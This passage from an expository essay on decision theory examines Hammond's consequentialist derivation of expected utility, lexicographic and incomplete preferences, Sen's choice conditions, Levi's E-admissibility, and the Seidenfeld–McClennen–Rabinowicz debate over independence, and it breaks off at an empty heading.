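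The end of a path has only one result, so the equation holds there. At a square, suppose the equation holds at each of the next nodes. An acceptable move leads to a node where at least one of the best results feasible from the square is still feasible. Because the agent ranks all results on a single ordering, the best results at that node are exactly the square's best results that are still feasible there. Together, the acceptable moves therefore lead to all of the square's best results and no others.

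At a chance node, each feasible result is a mixture with one component from each branch. Independence implies that replacing a component with a better one makes the mixture better, and replacing it with an equally good one leaves the mixture equally good. A mixture is therefore best if and only if every component is best on its own branch, so the equation holds here too. The same argument works at a node where the agent learns an uncertain fact, with the sure-thing principle in place of independence.

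The traveller in the airline draw is an agent of this kind. If Rome has a utility of 1, and Oslo and home each have a utility of 0, then the two lotteries with a 40% chance of Rome are worth 0.4 and the other three feasible results are worth 0. The rule then gives exactly the moves that the traveller accepted.

In the earlier paper on ethics, Hammond points out that the three premises therefore restrict behaviour only by requiring an ordering and independence. The premises do not favour any particular ordering.

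### Why expected utility also needs continuity

An ordering that satisfies independence may still have no utility function. Hammond gives an example with three consequences, which we can think of as a patient's full recovery, survival with a limp, and death. Between any two lotteries, the patient prefers the one with the lower chance of death. If the chances of death are equal, the patient prefers the one with the higher chance of full recovery. Such preferences are called *lexicographic* because they work like alphabetical order, where the second letter counts only if the first letters are the same.

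These preferences are complete and transitive. They also satisfy independence, because mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery shrinks the differences between them without reversing any. The patient can therefore meet all three premises in every finite tree.

Now suppose there were a utility function u whose expected value the patient maximised. The patient prefers b for certain to any lottery with a positive chance ε of death and a full recovery otherwise, so we would have

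$$u(b)>(1-\varepsilon)\,u(a)+\varepsilon\,u(c)\quad\text{for every }\varepsilon>0$$

As ε shrinks towards zero, the right side approaches u(a), so u(b) would have to be at least u(a). But the patient prefers full recovery to a limp, which requires u(a) to be greater than u(b), so no single utility function can represent the patient's preferences. Representing them takes two functions. The first gives 1 to both kinds of survival and 0 to death. The second, used only to break ties, gives 1 to full recovery and 0 to everything else. The three premises therefore allow two scales of value, as long as one has absolute priority over the other.

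To exclude such preferences, Hammond adds a premise about behaviour. It applies to any sequence of trees that differ only in the probabilities at their chance nodes, where those probabilities approach positive limits. If a move is acceptable in every tree from some point in the sequence onward, it must also be acceptable in the tree with the limiting probabilities.

The patient violates this premise. Suppose one operation gives a 50% chance of survival with a limp and another gives some chance of full recovery, with death the only other result in each case. The patient chooses the first operation if the second has a 49%, 49.9% or 49.99% chance of success, but finds only the second acceptable if its chance is exactly 50%.

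If continuity is added, a utility function follows from a theorem that Israel Herstein and John Milnor proved in 1953. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, like a temperature scale. Textbooks usually derive expected utility from completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, and Hammond's premises replace the first three. According to *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, if all four conditions are requirements of rationality, then so is having preferences that fit an expected-utility function.

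Unlike the other premises, continuity does not concern how a choice at one node fits with a choice at another. An agent can violate it without ever abandoning a plan or treating two trees with the same feasible set differently. Hammond calls continuity minor but necessary, and remarks that lexicographic preferences, which violate it, seem relevant to ethical arguments about competing claims. An agent who rejects continuity gives up the single utility function but still needs an ordering that satisfies independence.

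When events have no given probabilities, the premises do not separate the agent's beliefs from its desires, even with continuity. Suppose that in every state of the world the agent strictly ranks at least three consequences. The premises and continuity then give each pair of a state s and a consequence y a value v(s, y), and the agent maximises the sum of these values across states. If prizes add a lot to this sum when Red wins, the agent may think Red is likely to win or may value prizes more in that case.

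A further assumption, *state independence*, separates the two. It says that the agent ranks lotteries over consequences in the same way whichever state obtains. Each v(s, y) must then take the form

$$v(s,y)=k_s+w_s\,u(y),\qquad w_s>0$$

with one utility function u for every state. The weights give the agent's subjective probabilities: the probability of a state is its weight divided by the total. If only two horses are running and the weights are 3 for Red and 1 for Blue, the agent acts as if Red has a 75% chance of winning.

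### Replacing zero with an infinitesimal

An alternative to pruning zero-probability branches is to give them infinitesimal probabilities. Hammond develops this approach in detail in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, mainly for use in game theory. A number system is "non-Archimedean" if it contains a positive number ε so small that no finite number of copies of it adds up to more than 1.

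The proofs of ordering and independence carry over almost unchanged, because they use only the ordinary rules for adding, multiplying and comparing probabilities. Suppose a chance node leads home with probability 1 − ε and to a choice between Rome and Oslo with probability ε. The feasible set now has two members, (1 − ε)H + εR and (1 − ε)H + εO. Independence requires a traveller who prefers Rome to Oslo to prefer the first, so the unlikely choice no longer drops out of the calculation.

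An agent could satisfy independence while acting as if the infinitesimal ε were 0.1, so Hammond adds a *refinement* premise. When we replace each probability with the nearest ordinary number and prune any branch whose probability becomes zero, every move that was acceptable in the original tree must still be acceptable at the squares that remain. An infinitesimal chance can then break a tie but can never outweigh an ordinary difference in expected utility.

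If continuity also holds for ordinary probabilities, the agent first compares lotteries by their expected utility at ordinary probabilities. It moves on to smaller orders of probability only to break ties, and it uses the same utility function throughout. The patient, by contrast, prioritizes by kind of outcome rather than by size of probability.

### An ordering without probabilities or utilities

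Hammond's ordering proof compares lotteries but doesn't rely on their probabilities. In *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence*, Huntley and Troffaes (2011) prove a closely related result without probabilities or utilities. Their options are *gambles*, which assign a reward to every possible state of the world. The rewards need not be numbers. The agent's choice function picks at least one optimal gamble from any finite set, given any event the agent has learned.

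The agent solves a tree by listing its strategies, finding the gamble that each produces, and keeping every strategy whose gamble is optimal. Two trees that offer the same gambles, given the same information, therefore have the same optimal gambles. The method thus satisfies Hammond's consequentialism by construction, and the only remaining question is whether the solution of a tree agrees with the solutions of its subtrees.

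A solution is *subtree perfect* if, at every node that at least one of the chosen strategies can reach, those strategies prescribe from there on exactly what the agent would choose if the subtree stood alone. In Huntley and Troffaes's example, somebody can take scones or go on to choose between cake and ice cream. If their plan is to pass up the scones and have ice cream, then ice cream must also be their only choice when they face just cake and ice cream. If they have no preference between the two, the solution is not subtree perfect.

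According to the subtree perfectness theorem, a choice function passes in every tree if and only if it has three properties:

- The *conditioning property* says that if two gambles give the same rewards throughout an event, and one of them is optimal given that event, so is the other.
- The *intersection property* says that C(G) = C(F) ∩ G whenever G is a subset of F that contains at least one member of C(F).
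- The *mixture property* says that if all the gambles in a set are altered to give the same rewards outside some event, the optimal ones are those that were optimal given the event.

The intersection property is the equation from the tree with two squares. Huntley and Troffaes use a 1959 result by Kenneth Arrow to show that a choice function has this property if and only if it always selects the best options under some ordering. The mixture property is close to Hammond's sure-thing principle. These trees contain no known probabilities, so there is no independence axiom for such probabilities. The proof that the three properties are necessary requires only two small trees.

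Huntley and Troffaes also found a small gap between Hammond's formula and the idea behind it. Suppose two branches at a square both lead to Oslo for certain. An agent could accept one and refuse the other without violating the formula, because the choice set is {O} either way. But if only consequences matter, the agent should accept both. Under this stronger reading, each choice function with the three properties has exactly one behaviour rule. The gap does not affect Hammond's ordering result, because the proof needs only the formula.

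Their example of a rule that fails is pointwise dominance, which excludes a gamble only if another available gamble is never worse and sometimes better. Suppose X pays $3 if it rains and $1 if it stays dry, Y pays $1 if it rains and $4 if it stays dry, and Z pays $4 if it rains and $2 if it stays dry. Z dominates X, but neither of them dominates Y or is dominated by it. If the first square offers a choice between Z and moving to a second square with X and Y, the optimal gambles in the whole tree are Y and Z. This allows only Y at the second square, but X is also optimal when that square stands alone.

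The rule is therefore not subtree perfect, although backward induction still finds its optimal strategies. Dominance has no cycles, so the failure of subtree perfection comes from the pairs that dominance leaves unranked.

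## Where completeness comes from, and the tree in which a committee fails

In Hammond's theorem, completeness follows from the way he defines preference, before any tree appears. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that an agent must fill its preference gaps. The committee leaves some pairs unranked, and Hammond's definition counts these gaps as ties. The theorem excludes the committee because its preferences, with those ties included, are not transitive.

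### Completeness in one line

Since λ ≿ μ means only that λ is acceptable from the pair, completeness requires nothing more than a choice set that is never empty:

$$C(\{\lambda,\mu\})\neq\emptyset \;\Longrightarrow\; \lambda\succsim\mu \;\text{ or }\; \mu\succsim\lambda$$

The proof uses neither subtree consistency nor Hammond's consequentialism, and it works even for an agent with no views. Someone who orders lunch by pointing at the menu with their eyes closed finds every dish acceptable, and so has complete preferences in this sense.

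To justify the ban on empty choice sets, Hammond quotes Kenneth Arrow: "Abstention from a decision cannot exist." Hammond adds that this becomes true by definition if we count abstaining as an option whenever it is possible. Suppose the committee can walk away from A-minus and B, and walking away is worth (0,0). Both members prefer A-minus and B to walking away, so the committee still has to take one of them, and it still has no preference between the two.

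When both options are acceptable, the definition classes the agent as indifferent between them. In the earlier paper on ethics, Hammond compares a behaviour rule that accepts several moves to a consumer who is indifferent between several goods. Huntley and Troffaes interpret choice sets more cautiously: the agent would never select an option outside the set and cannot express any further preference among those inside it. This covers options the agent cannot compare as well as options it ranks equally. The mathematics is the same on either interpretation, and Huntley and Troffaes use the same one-line proof of completeness.

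Hammond says the theory has an advantage over older ones because it proves that behaviour must reveal a preference ordering, while they assume an ordering. For completeness the advantage is small, since any behaviour at all would reveal complete preferences. Hammond remarks that even most critics of expected-utility theory accept that preferences form an ordering. The exceptions Hammond names are Isaac Levi, Teddy Seidenfeld and Truman Bewley, who all developed theories that allow incomplete preferences.

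### Can choices reveal a gap?

Anthony DiGiovanni raised this point on 9 August 2026 in an online reply to Grilo's post about the 1988 paper. DiGiovanni objected that the theorem shows only that we can represent an agent's behaviour as if its preferences were complete, and wanted to know whether we should have complete preferences when we compare options and make decisions. DiGiovanni quoted the essay *Winning isn't enough* on arguments that an agent is disposed to play dominated strategies unless we can model it as an expected-utility maximiser. According to the essay, these arguments do not require anyone to write down exact probabilities and utilities and calculate the best policy.

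Grilo, who had only skimmed the paper, agreed and posted an explanation from Claude, the AI model that had written the summary. An agent who finds two options incomparable and picks arbitrarily will accept both, just like an agent who finds them equally good. Claude concluded that the theorem cannot distinguish the two agents.

DiGiovanni is right about the theorem's scope. Its premises restrict what an agent does at each node, not how it deliberates. If the committee always let its first member decide, its choices would reveal an ordering even though the two members agreed no more than before.

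Claude's conclusion holds for a single pair of options but not for several pairs taken together. The committee accepts either option from {A-minus, B} and either from {A, B}, but only A from {A, A-minus}. Anyone who watched it choose from all three pairs could therefore use the small-improvement test to find the gap in its preferences, without asking the members anything.

*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) reports a laboratory experiment on this problem in which subjects could select several options from each menu. The paper tests each subject's choices against three models of stable preferences that may include ties, gaps or both. One of the models explained the choices of nearly 60% of subjects well, typically with a single best-fitting preference relation for each subject.

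Some gaps in preferences don't show up in choices, however. Suppose two partners can only divide a fixed $8 between them, and each judges an option by their own expected share. Whatever one gains the other loses, so they never both prefer one option to another. The unanimity rule therefore accepts every division and every lottery over divisions. This committee satisfies all of Hammond's premises because it chooses exactly as an agent indifferent between all the options would.

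Hammond's 2022 claim that the theorem excludes incomparable consequences is therefore slightly too strong. The theorem excludes an agent that accepts both options whenever it has a gap between them, if at least one of its gaps remains when one of the options is slightly improved. The committee choosing among A, A-minus and B is such an agent, but the partners dividing $8 are not, because no change to a division makes both of them better off.

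### Judgements and choices

The committee's preferences look different depending on whether we take them from its members' shared judgements or from its choices. The first are sometimes called psychological preferences and the second revealed preferences.

| Pair | Shared judgement | Revealed preference |
|---|---|---|
| A and A-minus | A is better | strict preference for A |
| A and B | none | indifference |
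| A-minus and B | none | indifference |

The judgements are incomplete but contain no loops. The revealed preferences are complete but not transitive, because the committee is indifferent between A-minus and B, and between B and A, yet strictly prefers A to A-minus.

In *The Rationality of Choice*, Mandler (2025) argues that preferences can be incomplete if they are judgements about welfare, and that a sequence of them can be intransitive if they are choices. Neither need harm an agent, which can protect itself by keeping what it has until an unambiguously better option comes along. In *Economics without Preferences*, Mandler describes agents who approve a change only if all their conflicting attitudes agree on it, much like a unanimity rule with attitudes in place of members.

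A committee with this policy keeps A-minus when offered B and keeps B when offered A, but trades A-minus for A. These choices form a loop, even though the committee never trades for an option that both members like less.

The policy does not satisfy Hammond's premises. Whether the committee ends up with A or B depends on which one it already has, so it chooses differently from the same feasible set, unless the consequences include what it started with. Mandler's standard is whether the agent harms itself, and an agent can meet that standard even if it chooses differently in trees with the same feasible set.

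Other authors also deny that rationality requires completeness. *Choices without preferences* (2025) describes the axiom as neither normatively compelling nor psychologically plausible, and offers a rational analysis of decisions without it. In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, Bradley (2015) argues that once we drop completeness we should drop transitivity too, and require only Suzumura consistency, which forbids any loop of weak preferences that includes a strict one.

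The committee's judgements satisfy Suzumura consistency, because no weak preference connects B to either of the other options. But its revealed preferences violate it, because they form a loop with a weak preference for A-minus over B, another for B over A, and a strict one for A over A-minus. Calling the ties gaps would still not help the committee with Hammond's theorem, because the theorem's premises concern choice sets, which stay the same whatever we call the ties.

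### Contraction and expansion

We can locate the committee's problem without mentioning preferences at all. The tree with two squares gave an equation for any set G that lies within a feasible set F and contains at least one member of C(F):

$$C(G)=C(F)\cap G$$

The economist Amartya Sen separated two conditions that together amount to this equation. The first, *alpha*, is about contraction, or making a menu smaller. If an option is acceptable from the large menu, it must remain acceptable from any smaller menu that still includes it:

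$$C(F)\cap G\subseteq C(G)$$

For example, if the tallest building in Europe is in Warsaw, it must also be the tallest building in Warsaw. Huntley and Troffaes note that Roy Radner and Jacob Marschak called the same condition "independence of irrelevant alternatives" in a 1954 paper.

The second condition, *beta*, is about expansion. If two options are both acceptable from the small menu, then adding more options must leave both acceptable or neither:

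$$\lambda,\mu\in C(G)\;\Longrightarrow\;\big(\lambda\in C(F)\iff\mu\in C(F)\big)$$

If two buildings tie for the tallest in Warsaw and one of them is among the tallest in Europe, so is the other.

To recover the equation, suppose that C(F) contains some member λ of G. By alpha, every member of G that is in C(F), including λ, is also in C(G). Since λ is in both C(F) and C(G), beta implies that every other member of C(G) is in C(F) too. According to Dalton and Ghosal (2013), alpha and beta together fully characterise standard decision-making.

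The unanimity rule satisfies alpha. If no option on the large menu is better for both members than λ, then no option on a smaller menu is either. But the rule violates beta:

$$C(\{A^-,B\})=\{A^-,B\}\qquad\text{but}\qquad C(\{A,A^-,B\})=\{A,B\}$$

Here A⁻ stands for A-minus. Adding A to the menu makes A-minus unacceptable but leaves B acceptable, although the two were equally acceptable before.

The committee's choices still satisfy a weaker expansion condition, *gamma*, under which an option acceptable from each of two menus is also acceptable from the two combined. Sen proved that some relation between pairs of options can explain a choice function if and only if the function satisfies alpha and gamma.

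Removing unacceptable options from a menu also leaves the committee's choice unchanged. If A-minus disappears from the menu of three, the choice set is still {A, B}. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) bases an alternative notion of rationality on a condition of this kind, a version of alpha that applies to whole choice sets instead of single options. A problem arises only when the menu loses an option the committee would have accepted. For example, if A disappears, A-minus becomes acceptable again.

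### The failing tree

A decision tree can make A unavailable partway through. The tree can offer one of the committee's three options at the first decision node and the other two at a second, which allows three arrangements. In each, the equation requires the committee's choice from the later pair to consist of whichever of A and B are in that pair.

| Available at the first square | Available at the second | Choice from the later pair alone | Choice that the equation requires |
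|---|---|---|---|
| B | A, A-minus | A | A |
| A-minus | A, B | A, B | A, B |
| A | A-minus, B | A-minus, B | B |

Only the last tree causes a problem. At the first square, the committee can take A = (6,2) or move on. At the second, it chooses between A-minus = (5,1) and B = (2,6).

1. The feasible set is {A, A-minus, B}. The committee would accept A and B if all three were available at a single square, so Hammond's consequentialism requires the tree's choice set to be {A, B}.
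2. If the second square stood alone, the committee would accept either option there. Subtree consistency therefore makes both A-minus and B acceptable at the second square of the full tree.
3. At the first square, the committee can accept only A, only moving on, or both. The resulting choice sets are {A}, {A-minus, B} and {A, A-minus, B}, and none of these is {A, B}.

So no behaviour rule lets the committee follow the unanimity rule in single choices and also satisfy both premises in this tree.

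The conflict can leave both members worse off. Suppose the committee accepts both moves at each square. The unanimity rule allows it to pass up A because it might take B later. At the second square, the rule also allows it to take A-minus, because the members disagree about whether A-minus or B is better. After these two moves, the first member ends up with 5 instead of 6, and the second with 1 instead of 2. If the committee tossed a fair coin at each square, this would happen a quarter of the time.

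Both members know the whole tree from the start and their tastes never change, so the example doesn't depend on any mistake about the future. The tree has no chance node, so independence, which the committee satisfies, plays no part. Whatever the exact numbers, the same conflict arises whenever both members prefer A to A-minus but disagree about how B compares with A and with A-minus.

### Four responses

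The committee can respond in several ways, each of which gives up something different.

| Response | Accepts at the first square | Accepts at the second | Possible outcomes | Hammond's consequentialism | Subtree consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit A-minus | A or moving on | A-minus or B | A, A-minus, B | broken | kept |
| Avoid the second square | A | A-minus or B | A | broken | kept |
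| Exclude A-minus because A was forgone | A or moving on | B | A, B | kept | broken |
| Give the members fixed, equal weights | A or moving on | B | A, B | kept | kept |

Permitting A-minus is the simplest response, because the committee applies the unanimity rule to the options immediately available and ignores how it got there. But the committee can end up with an option that both members like less than one they passed up. Huntley and Troffaes warn of a similar danger for agents whose choice functions lack an ordering. Such an agent can still adopt a subtree-perfect solution, but it may allow plans that another available plan dominates.

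A committee that looks ahead can rule out A-minus by taking A at once, but then it also loses B. It would have accepted B if all three options had been available together, so the order of the choices changes what it may end up with.

If the committee remembers that it could have had A, it can move on and accept only B. That gives the same outcomes as a single choice from all three options, but the committee behaves differently at the second square than it would if it faced only that square.

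With equal weights, A and B each total 8 and A-minus totals 6, so the committee takes B at the second square, just as it does when it excludes A-minus because of the forgone A. The two responses differ only when the second square stands alone. In that case, equal weights still exclude A-minus, but the unanimity rule allows it.

The weighted committee satisfies both premises because its preferences are now complete. It prefers B to A-minus even though the first member doesn't. In the full tree, it would accept only A if the first member had more weight and only B if the second did.

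The committee could also reject the unrestricted domain and have no rule for this tree. But such trees are ordinary. Two partners might have to choose between signing with a supplier today and waiting for offers from two others tomorrow. A theory that excluded their problem would not help them decide.

### The same tree with states of the world in place of members

Huntley and Troffaes's example of pointwise dominance has the same structure as the committee's tree, with possible states of the world in place of committee members. Z dominates X, just as A is better than A-minus for both members. Dominance does not rank Y against X or Z, just as the committee does not rank B against A or A-minus.

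Their method satisfies Hammond's consequentialism by construction, so the conflict appears at the second square, where the chosen plans exclude X. This corresponds to excluding A-minus because the committee passed up A.

The same problem affects two rules for agents who use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. *Maximality* rejects an option if another has a higher expected value under every probability distribution in the range, so the distributions act like members of a committee. *E-admissibility* accepts an option if it has the highest expected value under at least one distribution in the range. Huntley and Troffaes point out that neither rule always produces an ordering, so neither is subtree perfect.

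But these rules, like dominance, still work with backward induction, and Huntley and Troffaes show that this guarantees a weaker kind of consistency. If the agent accepts a plan at the start, it would also accept the plan's continuation in each subtree the plan can reach, were that subtree to stand alone. However, a continuation may be acceptable by itself without belonging to any plan the agent accepted at the start.

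The committee accepts two plans, taking A at once or moving on and taking B. If it moves on, B is still acceptable at the second square, even if the committee considers that square afresh, so it never has to carry out a plan it would now reject. But A-minus is acceptable there too, since the unanimity rule gives the committee no reason to refuse it once A is gone.

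## Foresight without an ordering: letting the shape of the tree matter

The committee may well take A-minus if it reaches the second square, but at the first square it can predict what it would do later and treat that prediction as a limit on what it can achieve. "Move on, then take B" is then a real option only if the committee would take B at the second square. A committee that reasons this way rejects Hammond's consequentialism, because it does not count everything in Hammond's feasible set as achievable.

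### Present options and later choices

Isaac Levi distinguishes what an agent can choose now from what it can choose later. In *Consequentialism and sequential choice* (2012), he answers Hammond with a two-stage tree. The agent first goes left or right. Left leads to a choice between results 1 and 2, and right leads to a choice between 3 and 4. In the normal form, all four results are available at once, but at the first stage of the tree the agent can choose only left or right.

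Hammond opens his 1988 paper with the idea that we should value acts by their consequences, which he calls almost unquestioned. An agent can accept this idea and still treat the two forms differently. The consequence of going left is a choice between 1 and 2. If the agent expects to take 2, going left is worth only as much as 2, even if 1 is better.

Another of Levi's views supports drawing the line here. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, he holds that an agent still deciding among options cannot be certain which one it will choose, only that it will choose exactly one. At the first square, the committee is not yet deciding between A-minus and B, so it can predict that choice. If "move on, then take B" were already one of the options it was deciding among, it could not be certain whether it would follow that plan.

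Hammond could reply that every plan would be a real option if the committee gave an umpire complete instructions. But giving binding instructions is itself a move, and the committee's tree does not include that move.

### Predicting a choice between two acceptable moves

The addict's later choice is easy to predict because by then they strictly prefer to go on, but the committee's is harder because the unanimity rule permits both A-minus and B at the second square.

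Suppose it expects to take A-minus with probability q. Moving on is then worth

$$\big(5q+2(1-q),\;\;q+6(1-q)\big)=(2+3q,\;\;6-5q)$$

The first member prefers A, worth 6, whatever q is. The second member gets 2 from A and expects 6 − 5q from moving on, and so prefers A only if q is greater than 4/5. Foresight therefore rules out moving on only if the committee thinks it is more than 80% likely to take A-minus.

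| Prediction at the first square | Value of moving on | Acceptable at the first square | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The committee will take A-minus | (5,1) | A | A |
| A fair coin will decide | (3.5,3.5) | A or moving on | A, A-minus, B |
| The committee will take B | (2,6) | A or moving on | A, B |
| Each member expects the result they like less | (2,1) | A | A |

The last row describes a cautious committee whose members make incompatible predictions, since the first expects B and the second expects A-minus.

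Huntley and Troffaes describe a proposal by the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld for such cases. When an agent will find several moves acceptable at a later square, it should treat that square as a chance node and assume nothing about the probabilities. For the committee, q could then be anything from 0 to 1. That range gives the second member no reason to prefer A, so moving on remains acceptable and the committee may still end up with A-minus. To avoid the second square, the committee needs a more definite or more pessimistic prediction of its choice there.

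### Best under some weighting

Levi also proposed E-admissibility, a stricter test than the unanimity rule. The E stands for "expectation". For a committee, weightings of the members take the place of probability distributions, and an option is acceptable if it is best under at least one permitted weighting. Let w be the weight on the first member's utility u₁ and 1 − w the weight on the second member's utility u₂. An option x is acceptable from F if there is a permitted w such that

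$$w\,u_1(x)+(1-w)\,u_2(x)\;\ge\;w\,u_1(y)+(1-w)\,u_2(y)\quad\text{for every }y\in F$$

If the committee permits every weighting from 0 to 1, it does not need to compare the members' units of utility. Doubling all of one member's utilities can change which option is best under a given weighting, but not which options are best under at least one weighting.

To see how this differs from the unanimity rule, add a compromise, D = (3,3), to A = (6,2) and B = (2,6). The first member prefers A to D and the second prefers B to D, but each prefers D to the other's favourite. Neither A nor B is better than D for both members, so all three options are acceptable under the unanimity rule. The weighted totals give a different result:

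| Option | w = 0 | w = 1/4 | w = 1/2 | w = 3/4 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

At every weighting, either A or B is worth at least 4, so D is never best and E-admissibility excludes it. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2003) give an example with the same structure in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, but with a range of probabilities instead of weights on members. They note that Savage defended a precursor of Levi's rule for group decisions.

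E-admissibility depends on more than pairwise comparisons. D is acceptable when the only alternative is A, because it is then best whenever w is below 1/4. It is also acceptable when the only alternative is B, but not when both are available. The rule therefore violates gamma, the expansion condition that the unanimity rule satisfies. By Sen's result, no relation between pairs of options can explain the committee's choices under this rule.

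A fair coin toss between A and B is worth 4 to each member, so both would prefer it to D, although D may seem an attractive compromise because it gives them equal amounts. Schervish and colleagues prove that, when the set of permitted weightings includes its boundary, some mixture of the acceptable options always beats an excluded option under every weighting. If the committee can also choose any such mixture, the unanimity rule and E-admissibility therefore accept the same options. They disagree over D only because the coin toss is unavailable. If part of the boundary is missing, the two rules can disagree even when every mixture is available.

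### Choosing before or after a coin toss

Suppose now that a fair coin comes first. If it lands heads, the committee chooses between A and D, and if it lands tails, between B and D. There are four plans:

| After heads | After tails | First member | Second member |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 4 | 4 |
| A | D | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| D | B | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| D | D | 3 | 3 |

Under both the unanimity rule and E-admissibility, a committee that chooses a whole plan in advance will not take D both times, because taking A after heads and B after tails is better for both members. Both rules allow the other three plans.

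But if the committee waits for the coin, both rules allow it to take D whichever way the coin lands. D is best after heads if the first member's weight is at most 1/4, and after tails if that weight is at least 3/4. Each choice is therefore best under some weighting, but no single weighting supports both. The normal form and the tree have the same feasible set but different acceptable results, even under E-admissibility, which excludes more than the unanimity rule does.

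Seidenfeld (2007), in *Decision Theories for Some IPs*, uses a similar example to show that the two forms are generally not equivalent for agents with imprecise probabilities. There are two possible states, each with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. Gamble f pays 1 in the first state, g pays 1 in the second, and h always pays 0.4. A fair coin toss between f and g has an expected value of 0.5 whatever the probabilities of the states, so it is better than h. Once the coin has landed, though, the agent holds either f or g, whose expected value could be as low as 0.25. Under many decision rules, the agent should then switch to h.

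### Seidenfeld's case against dropping independence

If the two forms are not equivalent, an agent can reject the theorem without giving up foresight, but must then decide which part of expected-utility theory to drop. *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (Steele 2010) describes two plausible generalisations: cumulative prospect theory, which relaxes independence, and Levi's theory, which relaxes at least ordering. *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"* (Seidenfeld 1988) argues that the second is safer because an agent who drops independence will be incoherent over a sequence of choices, while an agent who follows Levi's theory need not be.

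Rabinowicz (1995) reconstructs the argument with a slightly different example in *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet*, a Swedish article on Seidenfeld's criticism of sophisticated violations of independence. Someone with Allais-type preferences prefers a certain $1 million to a 10/11 chance of $5 million, but prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million.

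At the first square, this person chooses between two branches. Each has an 11% chance of leading to a second square, and otherwise they win nothing. The free branch then offers a choice between $1 million and the 10/11 chance of $5 million. The other branch costs $10 and offers a choice between the same gamble and nothing.

A sophisticated chooser predicts that they would take the $1 million on the free branch, which gives an 11% chance of $1 million overall. On the branch with the $10 fee, they would take the gamble, which gives a 10% chance of $5 million overall. They prefer the second option even after the fee, so they pay it.

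Suppose we now replace the gamble on the costly branch with a sum of money that the person finds equally good, say $650,000. That branch then gives an 11% chance of $650,000, which is worse than the free branch's 11% chance of $1 million. The person therefore switches to the free branch, even though the $650,000 was as good as the gamble at the square where the gamble occurred.

The switch violates a principle that Rabinowicz calls *dynamic substitution*: replacing a move in a plan with another that is equally good at that square should not change whether the plan is acceptable. Expected-utility maximisers satisfy it. If we set the utility of nothing at zero and ignore the fee, we have

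$$u(650{,}000)=\tfrac{10}{11}\,u(5{,}000{,}000)\;\Longrightarrow\;0.11\,u(650{,}000)=0.10\,u(5{,}000{,}000)$$

Seidenfeld blames the switch on the failure of independence rather than on foresight.

The 1988 article also contains a result about the preferences in Ellsberg's problem. According to *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson 2026), this result applies to agents with complete preferences who expect to choose rationally even after making an irrational choice. Their own argument does not require agents to have that expectation, but it still assumes complete preferences, so neither result applies to a committee with preference gaps.

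### The replies by Hammond and McClennen

In 1988, an *Editors' Note* in *Economics and Philosophy* introduced two replies to Seidenfeld. McClennen preferred giving up independence to giving up ordering, while Hammond opposed giving up either.

In *Orderly Decision Theory*, Hammond (1988) defended expected-utility theory as a whole. His theorem supports this position because it derives both ordering and independence from the same premises, so for anyone who accepts those premises, dropping ordering is no safer than dropping independence. But Seidenfeld's standard is dynamic substitution, which an agent can satisfy while violating Hammond's consequentialism.

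McClennen objected that Seidenfeld's argument begs the question. Someone who violates independence already denies that replacing one result of a lottery with an equally good one preserves the lottery's value. They have no obvious reason to accept the same principle when the replacement occurs at a later choice node reached only by chance.

This is a strong objection, because the example uses dynamic substitution in this way. The person has an 11% probability of reaching the second square, and the replacement matters because they value lotteries differently before and after that chance event. Seidenfeld therefore needed an argument for dynamic substitution that did not assume independence.

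### What happens at a tie

Seidenfeld's *Rejoinder* (1988) offers such an argument, which Rabinowicz quotes. It assumes that the agent's values stay the same, that it has an ordering over plans, and that it finds the feasible plans by working backwards. The proof has four steps:

1. Let two moves be equally good at a later square, and let π and π′ be plans that differ only in which of these moves they include. Put both plans in a tree with a third plan that is worse than either.
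2. Both moves are acceptable at the later square, so both π and π′ are acceptable at the start.
3. Under an ordering, two options that are both acceptable from the same set must be equally good. The agent is therefore indifferent between π and π′.
4. Indifference is transitive under an ordering, so further replacements of this kind also leave the plan equally good. Equally good plans are acceptable from the same sets, which gives dynamic substitution.

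Rabinowicz objects to the second step. Suppose a person has an 11% chance of reaching a choice between the gamble and $650,000, and otherwise gets nothing. If they reach the choice, they are indifferent between the two. At the start, however, they prefer the plan to take the gamble, which gives a 10% chance of $5 million, to the plan to take the money, which gives an 11% chance of $650,000. The third plan is certain to give nothing. If they can rely on themselves to follow either of the first two plans, only the plan to take the gamble is acceptable.

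The person might not be able to rely on this, since at the later square they have no reason to prefer one move to the other. Rabinowicz therefore considers three ways to predict what happens at a tie:

| Prediction at a tie | Effect on the two plans | Problem for the proof |
|---|---|---|
| The person follows the plan unless another move is better | Both are feasible, but the gamble is better at the start | Step 2 fails |
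| The person is equally likely to make either move, and a plan is feasible only if they would complete it | Neither is feasible | Step 2 fails |
| The person is equally likely to make either move, and a plan is feasible if they might complete it | Both are feasible and have the same expected result | The ordering over plans becomes implausible |

In the last case, either plan gives a 5% chance of $5 million and a 5.5% chance of $650,000, because the person may depart from the plan at the tie. Both plans are then acceptable, as the second step requires. But if the gamble is removed from the later square, the plan to take the money gives an 11% chance of $650,000. That plan's value depends on which other plans are available, so the person has no reason to rank plans on one fixed ordering.

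Rabinowicz made the same objection in *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995). Seidenfeld replied in 2000 that the proof covers only agents whose preferences remain stable throughout. Rabinowicz's response, *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents* (2000), clarifies what stability means.

Stability, in the ordinary sense of the word, doesn't justify the second step. The person's tastes never change if they are always indifferent between the gamble and the $650,000 and always prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $650,000. A stricter definition could require the person to rank the two lotteries today as they will rank the two prizes later, but that would build independence into the definition, and McClennen's objection would apply again.

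### Why gaps are different

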